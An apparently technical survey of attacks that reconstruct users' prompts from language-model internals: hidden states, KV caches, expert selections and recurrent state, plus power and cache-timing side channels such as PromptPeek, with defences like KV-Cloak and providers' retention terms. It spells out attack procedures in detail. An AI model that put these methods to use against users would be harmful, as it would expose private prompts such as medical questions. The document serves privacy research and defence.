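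With eight sets of positions spread over 18 machines, Cascade ran a 128-token prompt through BERT-Base, a small older model, in 0.74 seconds. This normally takes 0.09 seconds, and it took 34 seconds under Puma, a cryptographic scheme. The researchers don't claim to have proved that Cascade is secure. Its protection depends on the machines staying separate, because owners who pooled their states would have the full set again.

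### Whether two prompts can share a hidden state

Token-by-token search would fail if different prompts often led to the same states. That might seem likely, since some of a model's steps, such as normalisation, discard information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that it almost never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. If s and s′ are two prompts, θ stands for the model's parameters, and r is the hidden state of the prompt's last token, the theorem states that with probability one

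s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

The probability is over the model's random initial weights. The theorem covers models with a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It holds after any finite number of ordinary training steps of moderate size.

The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their last states as a function of the model's parameters. It assumes that every step in the model is real-analytic, a strong kind of smoothness that common activation functions have. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random choice has no chance of hitting. It is therefore enough to find one parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last states, and the researchers do this by making the last token attend almost entirely to the first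 place where the prompts differ. They then show that training has no chance of moving randomly initialized parameters into the set where the two last states are the same.

Hand-chosen parameters can still create collisions. For example, if two vocabulary entries have identical embeddings, no attacker can use the states to tell them apart. The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the states are.

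The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so it does not strictly hold when numbers are rounded. A state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once the length passes about 3,900 tokens, so some of them must share a last state. However, only a tiny fraction of those prompts would be meaningful text.

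The researchers therefore also looked for collisions directly. They compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models and found no pair closer than 10^−6, their cutoff for a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. They then added every possible next token to the ten prompts with the closest states and compared the results, more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced none either, and it increased the smallest distance in all three models they compared with full-precision versions.

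An attacker's success depends on how large the noise is relative to the distances between states. Suppose Δ is the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens would produce after the same earlier text. If the observed state is off by less than Δ/2, it is still closest to the correct candidate's state, and the search succeeds. For example, if the states of the two most similar candidates are 0.6 apart, the search still succeeds when the error is less than 0.3.

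The paper's search algorithm, SIPIT, resembles that of Thomas and colleagues but orders the candidates using gradients, which indicate how to change a guess to bring its state closer to the observed one. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts from GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates at random took over an hour. Its success on the one prompt in ten that was a random sequence of tokens suggests that an attacker could also recover passwords and other text that a language model would predict badly.

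SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. This looks better than the 4-bit result in the table above, but the two tests used different models, texts and methods. A mismatch between the weights that produced the states and those the attacker ran could also explain the gap, since an attacker who copies the rounding exactly has less noise to deal with.

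Both searches need the states of every position at one layer. In theory the last state alone determines the prompt, but the researchers leave an efficient way to recover it to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* partly recovers the prompt from the last state by training T5-base, the model that earlier inverters used, on prompts and the states they produce in a public copy of the target. A small network first turns that state, a vector of 2,048 numbers, into 48 vectors that T5 can take as input. The reconstructions keep a prompt's meaning but not its exact words.

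In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski attack GPT-2 by adjusting a continuous stand-in for each token until its last-layer state matches the target, then picking a real token. On ten-token prompts, the attack recovered 66.9% exactly, and 97.5% when it considered more candidates at the end, so most of its errors were close to correct.

### Attackers who lack the weights

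Dong and colleagues tested attacks with and without access to the weights on six open models: two general Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, one with 70 billion, a Llama 2 model, and two Qwen models, one specialised for code. With the weights, their attack starts from made-up embeddings and adjusts them until the model's states match the observed ones. This worked well on states taken after two layers, but the adjustments became unstable for deeper layers. For those, the attack forms each embedding by mixing 4,096 fixed vectors, which requires adjusting about 30 times fewer numbers per token than choosing among all the vocabulary entries.

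The best-known result came from this attack, which recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. Its token F1 was 86.88, meaning roughly seven in eight tokens were right, and most of the meaning was still readable. In a shorter example, the attack wrote "boyfriend" for "friend" because the two words have similar embeddings.

An attacker without the weights can train an inverter, a model that reconstructs prompts from hidden states. Training requires the states of known prompts, which a safety auditor could get by sending its own requests through the service. Dong and colleagues trained T5-base on pairs of prompts and states from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It recovered 61.4% of short prompts from Instructions-2M exactly, nearly twice the share that PILS recovered from a Llama 3.1 model's output probabilities, so hidden states seem to help an attacker a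 lot even without the weights.

The inverter did worse on prompts unlike its training data. It recovered 13% of somewhat longer general requests exactly, and none of a set of synthetic system prompts, although it got most of their words. A version trained on general requests reached a token F1 of about 82 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens, but failed on programming questions. Its errors were also harder to notice than those of the weight-based attack, which leaves odd foreign words where it fails. The inverter writes fluent text and may leave out whole sentences, so an attacker might not notice that the second half of a patient's message was missing.

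A fine-tuned model may be only partly secret. Dong and colleagues could identify almost perfectly which open model a fine-tuned model came from by examining its hidden states. They then trained a copy of that base model to imitate the target and attacked the copy, but token F1 reached only 43 on mental-health messages. Qu and colleagues recovered 85.4% of tokens on Guanaco-65B in an easier setting, where the attacker knew the base model exactly and lacked only some of the small adapters that a user had added. Their attack estimated the missing adapters and the prompt together.

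Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, assume that a participant knows only the layers on its own machine. They compared the hidden states for "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with those for the same sentence with "cat" in place of "dog". After one layer, the states differed far more at the changed word than at the words that followed. States of sequences that end in the same token therefore tend to cluster.

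The attacker can therefore treat the problem as classification. It joins the network as an ordinary user, sends its own prompts, and records the states that reach its own layers. It then trains a classifier to predict the token behind each state. The classifier processes each state separately, so a mistake on one token hardly affects the next, and long prompts cause no special difficulty.

Luo and colleagues tested three attackers. The first two could send unlimited requests and had practice text, which came from the same source as the target prompts for the first attacker and from a different source for the second. Both recovered more than 90% of tokens in most tests. The third could send only a limited number of requests and had no practice text. It identified the main words by comparing hidden states with the few it had collected, then filled in the rest with a language model, and usually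 recovered more than half of the tokens.

### The attacker's place among the layers

Qu and colleagues placed their attacker last in a chain of four, the most difficult position, where it received states that had already passed through about three-quarters of Llama-65B. The attack first searches for embeddings that would produce those states, while keeping them close to real token embeddings. It then uses the states and a language model to choose among the nearest tokens. On a set of airline reviews, it recovered 88.4% of tokens, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier method.

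The table shows how much depth helped in two other experiments, where the attackers knew all the weights. The models and texts differ, so only the change along each row is meaningful.

| Attack | Near the start | Near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% of prompts exact, layer 1 | 99.7% exact, layer 26 |
| Dong and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | 52.6% of prompts exact, layer 2 | 4.0% exact, layer 32 |

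Luo and colleagues, whose attackers lacked the earlier layers' weights, also found that states from early layers revealed more than states from later ones. Depth therefore protects the user mainly when the attacker lacks the weights or uses a method that works poorly on deep layers. Token-by-token search avoids this difficulty because it runs the model forwards, without tracing the calculation back through the layers. Each test takes longer at deeper layers, but in the SIPIT experiments total time rose only slightly.

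A user who runs a few layers at home and sends the rest to strangers would need to change the states before sending them to keep the prompt private. Adding a lot of noise doesn't seem to be enough, since Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5% of tokens after adding noise with a standard deviation of 1. Dong and colleagues tried rounding the model's numbers, randomly dropping some of them, adding noise to the embeddings, and a form of differential privacy, which adds noise calibrated to give a formal privacy guarantee. None of these methods stopped the learned inverter without badly damaging the model's answers.

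*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which the user's device runs a small component trained to remove sensitive details from the states while keeping what the model needs. It made inference 5.6 to 8.4% slower. In tests on airline reviews, an attacker could still see that someone had reviewed a flight, but recovered the wrong flight numbers and dates. At one setting, the attacker still recovered 59.4% of a short review.

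In medical texts, the component protected drug names and conditions. This seems unlikely to fully protect the patient's question, because a useful answer has to mention warfarin or at least blood thinners, and the last participant in the chain still sees that answer.

### When the attacker already has the text

Most parties able to see a model's hidden states run the model, so they already have the prompt and don't need to reconstruct it. Hidden states are also bulky. For a 100-token prompt, the hidden states from one layer, at 4,096 16-bit numbers per token, take about 0.8 megabytes. That is roughly two thousand times the size of the text, so an operator is unlikely to keep many by accident.

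The objection fails for distributed inference, where the weights are public and later participants never had the text. It also fails for services that scramble hidden states to keep the host from reading the prompt. A customer might pay more for such a service and get no protection if the host can undo the scrambling in two minutes.

A company might delete prompts on schedule but keep their hidden states to train safety probes, on the view that the states are only numbers. Anyone who later obtained the states and the model's weights could recover the text, even if the company had deleted the token IDs that vLLM stores alongside exported states. Keeping only the last token's state would be safer, since nobody has yet shown an efficient way to recover exact text from one state in a large model, though a trained decoder might still get the gist.

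*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* argues that companies should give stored hidden states the same legal protection as the prompts themselves. It contrasts its finding with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a language model's parameters don't count as personal data. That opinion concerned what a model retains from its training text, whereas hidden states come from one person's prompt, and an attacker with the weights can often reconstruct the prompt from them. If the patient asked the clinic to delete the question about warfarin, deleting only the text would leave a recoverable copy wherever someone had kept the states.

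## Reconstructing a prompt from caches, expert selections and recurrent state

Providers seldom have a reason to keep hidden states, but they routinely keep the KV cache because reusing it saves money. They may send it between machines or write it to disk after the answer has gone out. Expert selections can also leave the machine that produced them, as can recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that some newer models carry through a conversation. In each case, someone who never handled the patient's question about warfarin could hold numbers that the model computed from it.

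### Matching cache entries to tokens

At each layer, the model multiplies the hidden state x_i of token *i* by fixed matrices to get that token's key and value:

k_i = x_i W_k R_i  and  v_i = x_i W_v

W_k and W_v are model weights, and R_i is a rotation that encodes the token's position. Each cache entry therefore belongs to one token, so anyone who holds the cache can count the tokens and see their order. An entry above the first layer also depends on earlier tokens but never on later ones, so an attacker can work from left to right, as in the search over hidden states.

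In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 130 kilobytes per token, so a thousand-token prompt, which is a few kilobytes of text, produces about 130 megabytes of cache. Large services often process the prompt on one machine and write the answer on another, so they have to send the cache between them. According to *Shadow in the Cache*, they almost always send and store it unencrypted to save time. Some services run the model inside protected hardware to hide prompts from the operator, but leave the cache outside because it is so large. The attacker in the paper is the operator of such a service, who has the cache and the weights but can't see the text.

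The simplest attack reverses the multiplication by W_v. If W_v is square and invertible, then x_i = v_i W_v⁻¹, which at the first layer leads to the token's embedding. This worked perfectly on the original LLaMA 7B from 2023. Most newer models shrink their keys and values to save memory (from 4,096 numbers to 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B), so many different hidden states produce the same cache entry. The attack failed on most of these models at the first layer and on all of them at later layers.

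The second attack uses the same token-by-token search on the cache as on hidden states. It only has to distinguish between tokens in the vocabulary, which takes much less information, and one layer's entries are enough. The attacker tests likely tokens in batches of 256 and accepts a token if its distance from the stolen entry is more than three standard deviations below the batch average.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 samples of real chatbot conversations. On five models whose exact weights the attacker had, ROUGE-L ranged from 0.36 to 0.84 depending on the model and layer. These scores are low for a rule that accepts only about 0.13% of wrong tokens, because the errors accumulate. If 63 wrong candidates come before the right one, the attacker has about a 92% chance of rejecting them all. If that happened at every position, the attacker would recover a 50-token prompt in full less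 than 2% of the time. Accepting one wrong token also spoils the comparison for the tokens after it.

An attacker who can send known prompts and see their caches can measure the typical distances and set a better threshold, and an operator can easily do this. With the better threshold, ROUGE-L was at least 0.977 for all five models at every layer tested. The basic attack took only about five seconds per layer on Llama 3.2 1B, and about two seconds when it tried just the most likely eighth of the vocabulary.

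The attacker needs the model's weights or similar ones. The researchers attacked a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B using only the original model's weights, and the improved attack scored 0.87 at the first layer, 0.12 at the middle layer and 0.48 at the last. An attacker who has only the base model evidently needs the cache from the right layer, although the researchers call the attack universal. When they used LLaMA 7B's weights against Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained separately, the attack recovered almost nothing. Someone who stole a closed model's cache without its weights would probably do no better, but an employee of the company that runs the model may have access to both.

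In the third attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content", because the model needs new tokens before it can continue from a cache. The model's answers scored 0.42 on average, enough to reveal the subject of many conversations. The attack needs the cache from every layer, but no search. The researchers also expect it to work when a service has discarded some cache entries to save memory, which would disrupt the token-by-token comparison.

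### KV-Cloak and its cost

The same paper proposes a defence, KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache whenever it leaves protected memory. Serving software stores the cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. If K is the table of keys for one block, with a row for each token, KV-Cloak stores

K′ = S P (K + A) M

S and M are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. P shuffles the rows in a new random order for every block, and A is a secret table containing some unusually large numbers. The software doesn't have to store the shuffle, because it can tell from the large numbers where each row went. It also doesn't have to put the rows back in order, since each key already encodes its position and each value moves with its key. KV-Cloak treats the values the same way.

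A simpler version, K′ = SKM, would not be safe. An attacker who sent two chosen prompts and subtracted one scrambled block from the other would get S(K₁ − K₂)M, and enough of these differences would reveal S and M. A fresh shuffle means the attacker must also guess the row order, which multiplies the work by *b*! for a block of *b* tokens.

The researchers consider this infeasible for blocks of 16, 32 or 64 rows, but 16 looks borderline. They estimate the number of steps as (b²d + bd²) × b!, where *b* is the number of rows in a block and *d* is the number of columns. With 16 rows and 128 columns, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ steps, which a fast graphics processor could do in roughly a day. The formula leaves out constant factors, so the real number may be much higher. A block of 32 would be infeasible, since 32! alone is more than 10³⁵.

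In the researchers' own tests, none of the three attacks scored above 0.07 against KV-Cloak on the three models with results in the main comparison. KV-Cloak hardly changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and reading comprehension. Adding random noise to the cache did much worse. On Llama 3.2 1B, the improved matching attack still scored about 0.97 or better with enough noise to cut the reading score from 0.457 to 0.258.

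KV-Cloak took 15.4 milliseconds per gigabyte of cache, or 0.45% of the time needed to compute that gigabyte. Standard AES encryption took about three seconds per gigabyte, nearly as long as computing the cache. The comparison probably favors KV-Cloak, because the researchers used a simple program without custom GPU code.

KV-Cloak's secret matrices for Llama 3.1 8B take up only 898 kilobytes. They have to be stored where the operator can't read them, since anyone who has them can unscramble the cache. KV-Cloak doesn't yet work with models whose numbers are rounded to 8-bit or 4-bit integers, and a long-running service would need a way to replace the matrices regularly.

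### Expert selections

A record of expert selections is tiny by comparison. The smaller gpt-oss model, which Nuriyev and Kulp studied, has 32 experts at each of 24 layers and picks four of them for each token. There are 35,960 ways to choose four experts from 32, so the record for one token holds at most

24 × log₂(35,960) ≈ 363 bits

or about 45 bytes. The model doesn't use all the combinations equally. When Nuriyev and Kulp counted how often each one occurred, the uncertainty at the separate layers added up to 206 bits. Even this is a ceiling, because the layers partly repeat each other, especially the first seven. Both figures are far above the 17.6 bits that would identify any token in the vocabulary, so the record has plenty of room for the text, although some of it reflects the context and not the token itself.

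The decoder that worked on one token at a time identified 63.1% of tokens, and the right token was among its first ten guesses 84.3% of the time. The larger decoder, which identified 91.2%, turns each layer's record into a row of 32 zeros and ones, with ones marking the four chosen experts. It can also use what comes before and after each token.

At 91.2% accuracy, about three tokens in each passage are wrong. The right token was among the decoder's first ten guesses 94.8% of the time, so choosing perfectly from those ten would fix only about two-fifths of the errors. A reader would still understand most passages, but a wrong digit in a dose or a password could matter a lot.

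Nuriyev and Kulp replaced some of the recorded experts with random ones to imitate the errors an attacker might make when inferring the experts from hardware measurements. Accuracy fell as the share of random experts grew, but the decoder still recovered part of the text.

All their strongest results are for 32-token passages run through the model separately, so no token had more than 31 others before it. The patient's question comes after a page of instructions, which may change the experts that the same word goes to. An attacker who knew the instructions could train a decoder on passages that follow them, but nobody has shown how well this would work over hundreds or thousands of tokens.

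The main tests also assume a record from all 24 layers. A participant in distributed inference would have the record for its own layers only, and Nuriyev and Kulp didn't measure how much text that would reveal. They also didn't test a decoder on a different model or on one whose experts had been renumbered.

They suggest periodically renumbering the experts, adding some randomness to the choice, or doing dummy work to hide it, but haven't measured the drawbacks of any of these. Their main advice is that a company that logs expert selections should protect the logs as carefully as the text. Since one token's record is so small, an engineer could easily include it in a performance log without thinking of it as a copy of the prompt.

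### What recurrent state remembers

A KV cache grows with every token and takes up a lot of memory in long conversations. Hybrid models such as Qwen3.5-397B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super replace part of the cache with recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that each token updates. Each number mixes contributions from many tokens, so there is no separate entry for "warfarin" that the operator could delete or an attacker could match.

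To test what an attacker could still learn, Fu and colleagues gave small hybrid models short histories of invented people. Each history contained a private "condition" and a "vault word", both with four possible values, and rules for how the assistant should respond. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the recurrent states from some people's histories and tested them on states from other people's histories, which were worded differently.

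For Qwen3.5-2B, the attacker saw only 8,192 of the 4.7 million numbers in the state, or 0.174%, and the researchers reduced each one to a whole number from 0 to 8. From these, the classifier identified the condition correctly for 83.6% of people in one run and 89.1% in another, compared with 25% for guessing. It was less accurate on the vault word, at 43.0% and 33.6%, and on the three response rules, at 35 to 50%.

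The researchers also added noise in tests on the even smaller Granite-4.0-H-350M. Without noise, the classifier identified the response rule every time and the condition 68.8% and 82.8% of the time in two runs. Noise with a standard deviation of 2, which is large for numbers that only run from 0 to 8, reduced accuracy to about 70% for the rule and 40% for the condition. An attacker who knew where to look could identify the condition 75.0% of the time from just 32 well-chosen numbers.

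The state also contained information about authors that the model had not been given directly. Fu and colleagues used comments by 300 synthetic authors, without their profiles. Estimates of age from the Qwen model's state were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median. The state also helped predict sex, relationship status and education.

Much of this outlasted the private part of the conversation. After 24 more turns about public matters, the same classifier, without retraining, still identified the condition for 42.2% of people. As a control, the researchers kept the public turns the same but replaced the private condition in the history, and the classifier found the original condition only 21.1% of the time. For the response rule, the figures were 45.3% and 25.8%. The conversations were fairly short, at just under 950 tokens, so the test doesn't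 show how long such traces last in real use.

The old information also affected the model's next answer. Fu and colleagues took pairs of conversations that differed only in a response rule and, before the next question, copied the recurrent state of one into the other, leaving the KV cache unchanged. In all 384 pairs, this moved the model towards the answer required by the rule in the conversation the state came from. The average shift was 1.8 logits, which multiplies the odds of that answer over the original one by about six, though the model's answer may not have changed. An operator who removed an instruction from the text and the KV cache but reused the recurrent state would leave some of the instruction's influence in place.

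These tests didn't recover any text. The attacker chose among four known options or estimated a personal attribute, and most of the histories followed templates. Recovering text from a recurrent state would probably be much harder than from a KV cache, because an attacker who has only the latest state can't confirm the first token before guessing the second. But an operator with the whole state and the weights has far more information than 8,192 coarse numbers, so these results don't put an upper limit on what it could learn.

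### What power readings add

Fu and colleagues then tried to learn the same kinds of facts without reading the state. In the first experiment, a programmable chip on a test board did part of the calculation that uses the state. It followed the same steps in the same order for every person, but its power use varied with the numbers it processed. From these variations, a classifier identified the condition for 51 of 64 new people, the vault word for 49, and both for 40. When public data replaced the private state, the classifier got both right for only five people.

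In the control run, the classifier still found the vault word for 25 people, more than the 16 expected from guessing, because other numbers in the calculation also came from the private history. The researchers therefore repeated the test with those numbers fixed for everyone, and the classifier got both facts right for 34 people, against five in the control. This attack needs physical access to the chip and many repetitions, with 1.6 million recordings in the first test, including the controls. A busy data-centre processor would also be much noisier than a test board.

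The second experiment used an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor that its operator can divide into isolated partitions. The model, Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, has both recurrent state and experts. The private history influences the state, which influences the experts that the model picks, even for public text. The researchers processed a private conversation together with 15 copies of a public one. The more the private conversation's experts differed from the public one's, the more groups of experts the processor had to run and the longer it took. A user with an ordinary account and no access to the victim's partition could detect the longer run because the power use of the whole device dropped later.

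When only the recurrent state came from the private history, age estimates for 60 authors were off by 7.78 years on average, compared with 11.33 years for always guessing the median. Collecting the readings took more than five minutes per author. In a more realistic test, a service kept each conversation's complete cache, and the same account sent the public requests and measured the power draw. The average error rose to 9.64 years, less than two years better than guessing the median.

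Even in the more realistic test, the service let the attacker's account add text to the stored private conversations, although it returned no answers. A well-run service wouldn't let a stranger continue a patient's conversation. The operator could block this route by hiding the device's power readings, as Nvidia recommended for partitioned processors after earlier research. On the researchers' machine, an ordinary account inside a partition could still read them.

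### Who keeps these signals, and for how long

Of the three signals, the large providers document storage in detail only for the KV cache. OpenAI turns prompt caching on by default and explains that it stores key and value tensors rather than the tokens themselves. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* and Anthropic's *API and data retention* describe similar caches but treat them differently under zero data retention.

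| Provider | Where it keeps cached tensors | Longest documented time | Under zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | memory, or encrypted storage on the machine with the graphics processor | 24 hours | a listed limitation on services that otherwise qualify |
| Google Cloud, for Gemini | memory, then encrypted storage when memory runs out | 24 hours | customer data, but customers can turn off storage or all caching |
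| Google Cloud, for OpenAI's main models | memory | 24 hours | allowed |
| Anthropic | memory | 5 minutes, or 1 hour at extra cost | allowed |

Other hosts offer similar terms. Microsoft clears its in-memory caches within an hour of their last use but keeps tensors on local storage for up to 24 hours under an extended option. DeepInfra lets customers hold the start of a prompt in the cache for five minutes or an hour (*Prompt Cache Retention*). OpenAI and Google encrypt stored tensors, which suggests that the overhead of encryption is less of an obstacle than the KV-Cloak measurements imply, at least for storage. Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk, but not against an operator who holds the keys.

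OpenAI's default settings could easily put the clinic's patient questions in the cache. Its newer models cache prompts of at least 1,024 tokens and, unless the developer chooses otherwise, save everything up to the end of the user's latest message. If the system prompt and the patient's question together reach that length, the tensors for both are cached. The software firm can keep the question out by marking the end of its instructions as the only point to save up to. It can't delete an entry afterwards, because OpenAI offers no way to clear the cache by hand.

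Whether keeping cached tensors breaks a promise of zero retention depends on the wording. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises not to keep eligible customers' prompts or model responses after processing a request. Cached tensors are neither, and OpenAI lists them separately. For customers with zero retention, it keeps the cache only in memory by default where the model supports this, which GPT-5.5 does not. Anthropic promises not to store prompts or responses "at rest", which doesn't rule out keeping tensors in memory.

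Most commercial services, including some that don't advertise caching, move cached tensors to fast local disks. In *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?*, Clark (2025) argues on behalf of OpenRouter that this isn't retention, because the tensors last only briefly, don't line up with tokens and would be hard to turn back into text. OpenRouter therefore allows such services to qualify for zero retention if they store nothing else, and considers Google's position too strict.

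*Shadow in the Cache* weakens the technical part of this argument, because the entries did line up with tokens and one layer was enough to recover nearly the whole prompt. Clark acknowledges that recent work had challenged the assumption, and suggests that a state-level attacker with physical access might be able to recover a prompt. But someone with the weights and an unencrypted cache may need only seconds of computing per prompt. Clark argues more convincingly that the same numbers also sit in ordinary memory, so an encrypted disk adds little risk. Still, a disk can keep them after the machine restarts, and storing them for 24 hours instead of five minutes leaves more time for someone to obtain them through an intrusion or a court order.

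Caching software finds matching entries using hashes, which are short fingerprints of the prompt. Google Cloud's documentation for an earlier generation of Claude models classes these hashes as "Service Data", which doesn't get the extra protection of "Customer Data". Nobody can recover a prompt by reversing a good hash, but someone who has the hash can check a guess at the whole prompt, unless the hash was made with a secret key.

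The providers' terms are less clear about logged activations and expert selections. Google Cloud counts "derived data" in its Gemini cache as customer data, and extending that definition to activations and expert selections seems safest. OpenAI distinguishes customer content in its abuse logs from metadata derived from that content, such as classifier outputs, and its zero-retention terms exclude customer content from those logs. A saved hidden state could count as either. Anthropic promises to keep only what a feature technically needs, which ought to rule out saving activations for research, although its definition of zero retention mentions only prompts and responses. Hybrid models raise the same problem. A service that resumes a conversation from a cache must also restore the recurrent state, which a term covering only key and value tensors leaves out.

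For some customers, the stored text matters more than the cache. Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and their later versions, and doesn't offer zero retention for them without special permission. If a clinic used one of these models, Anthropic would store a patient's question for 30 days, long after the cached tensors were gone.

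## What other customers and network observers can learn

A provider's other customers can learn from a shared cache that somebody recently sent a particular text, though they can't read the cache itself. The owner of the Wi-Fi hotspot that the patient uses can measure the packets carrying the clinic assistant's answer but can't decrypt them. Both see much less than the operator does and have to guess most of the text.

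### What a cache hit gives away

vLLM labels each 16-token block of a cached prompt with a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's label. A new request can therefore reuse stored blocks only up to the first one that differs.

When a request begins with the same text as a cached prompt, the service can reuse earlier computation and start answering sooner. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cache that contains "The quick brown fox jumps". A request that begins "The quick brown fox runs" can reuse the computation for the first four words, while "A quick brown fox jumps" can't reuse any because its first word differs. So an attacker who sends a long text and gets an unusually fast reply learns that another customer sent something with the same beginning. Many services also report the number of reused tokens, because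 they charge less for them.

Even a yes-or-no answer can be useful. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that someone with a supposedly leaked system prompt could check whether it is genuine, since a hit would show that somebody was using it. The same test works on a confidential document that a company may have given to a model.

An attacker who knows how a prompt begins can also try to extend it. After "I missed two doses of", the attacker could try "aspirin", "insulin" and "warfarin", keep whichever lengthens the match, and go on to the next word. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes a version in which a language model proposes the candidates and the attacker measures the time to first token for each one. This resembles the search over hidden states, except that each guess requires a request and reveals very little information.

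Providers share caches between users to save money and time. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in one set of ChatGPT conversations, cache reuse between users was 25.49%, compared with 7.06% within a single user's requests. Giving each user a separate cache lengthened the wait for the first token by 8.3 to 38.9% on Llama 2 70B.

### PromptPeek

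In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe PromptPeek, an attack that doesn't require precise timing. SGLang, an open-source serving program like vLLM, could sort waiting requests by how much of their text was already in the cache. PromptPeek uses the order in which the attacker's own requests come back.

Suppose the attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are" from someone's prompt. The attacker uses a language model on their own computer to get three likely next words, "a", "an" and "the", and one very unlikely one, such as "%". They send a batch of identical dummy requests, "Imagine you are %", then the three candidates, then another batch of dummies. The first dummies keep the processor busy, so the other requests queue, and they also put "Imagine you are %" in the cache. Every waiting dummy now matches four cached tokens. The wrong candidates match only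 three, so the scheduler moves them to the back. The right one, "an", matches four because the victim's prompt is in the cache, so it keeps its place between the two batches of dummies.

In tests with Llama 2 13B on one graphics processor, PromptPeek had an average success rate of 95% without background knowledge, counting partly recovered prompts as successes. It fully recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions and 120 of 153 role-playing prompts, but only 56 of 180 prompts from an online marketplace. The marketplace prompts had typos, emojis and odd formatting that were hard to predict. Each prompt took an average of 1,502 to 4,843 guesses, depending on the collection it came from.

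Knowing the template around the secret helped a lot. For a fitness prompt with blanks for gender, age, weight and height, the attack needed 60 guesses to fill in all four. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, it needed 4,093 guesses to find the token "Frank" without background knowledge and 24 with some.

These counts leave out the dummy requests. The test server ran up to 16 requests at once, and each batch of dummies has to be larger than that. An attacker who tests one candidate at a time, as in these measurements, sends at least 34 dummies with every guess, so 60 guesses take about 2,100 requests.

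The victim's text also has to stay in the cache throughout the attack. PromptPeek recovered nearly whole prompts with up to 200 simulated users, but those users together sent less than one request a second. Recovery got worse with more users because their requests pushed the victim's text out of the cache. A large service spreads requests over many machines, so a guess may never reach the one that holds the victim's text. Wu and colleagues left attacks on public services to future work.

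### The 2024 audit of commercial services

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers to find out which ones cached prompts and whether different customers shared the cache. One account sent a string of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent. A second account then sent a string with the same first 95%, and the researchers timed the reply. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for new strings, and counted a provider as caching only if chance would produce such a large difference less than about once in 100 million tests.

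Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared a cache. At OpenAI, the shared cache was for an embedding model, which turns text into vectors for uses such as search. The cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini was shared only within an organisation, as OpenAI's documentation stated.

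Gu and colleagues couldn't recover prompts this way in practice. One extra cached token saved too little time for them to detect reliably, and a single wrong token makes every later guess wrong. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt caches the attacker's own guess. The signal was fairly strong when about a thousand tokens or more matched, but disappeared for short texts. They were similarly doubtful about *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), an earlier study that recovered prompts from shared caches in simulation, because it ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and needed more than 200 measurements per token.

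The researchers reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Where the Savings Go* that commercial services now limit a cache to one organisation, workspace or account.

### When a relay puts its customers in one cache

This limit doesn't separate a relay's customers from each other, because their requests reach the provider under the relay's own accounts. Sun and colleagues (2026) call this key pooling and test for it with four requests. The test uses two customers of the same relay, Alice and Bob, and two long random texts that nobody has sent before, P and P′. After each request, the researchers note how many input tokens the provider reports reading from its cache.

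| Request | Sender | Text | Cached tokens if they share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | P | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | P | h | 0 |
| 3 | Alice | P | h | h |
| 4 | Bob | P′ | 0 | 0 |

Here h is some positive number of tokens. The second request is the attack, and the others are controls. The first confirms that P was new. The third confirms that the provider cached P, because otherwise a zero for Bob could mean that caching had failed. The fourth confirms that the provider doesn't report hits for text it has never received. The pattern [0, h, h, 0] means that Bob read something Alice had put in the cache, and [0, 0, h, 0] means that he couldn't.

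The researchers ran the test on five open-source gateways, the programs that relays use to manage customers and forward requests: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. When both customers shared one provider credential, all five gave [0, 1408, 1408, 0] with OpenAI and the same pattern with Anthropic, where h was between 1,066 and 1,074. No gateway tied customers to separate credentials by default. Three picked a credential separately for each request, so an operator who bought more accounts would spread each customer's prompts over more caches.

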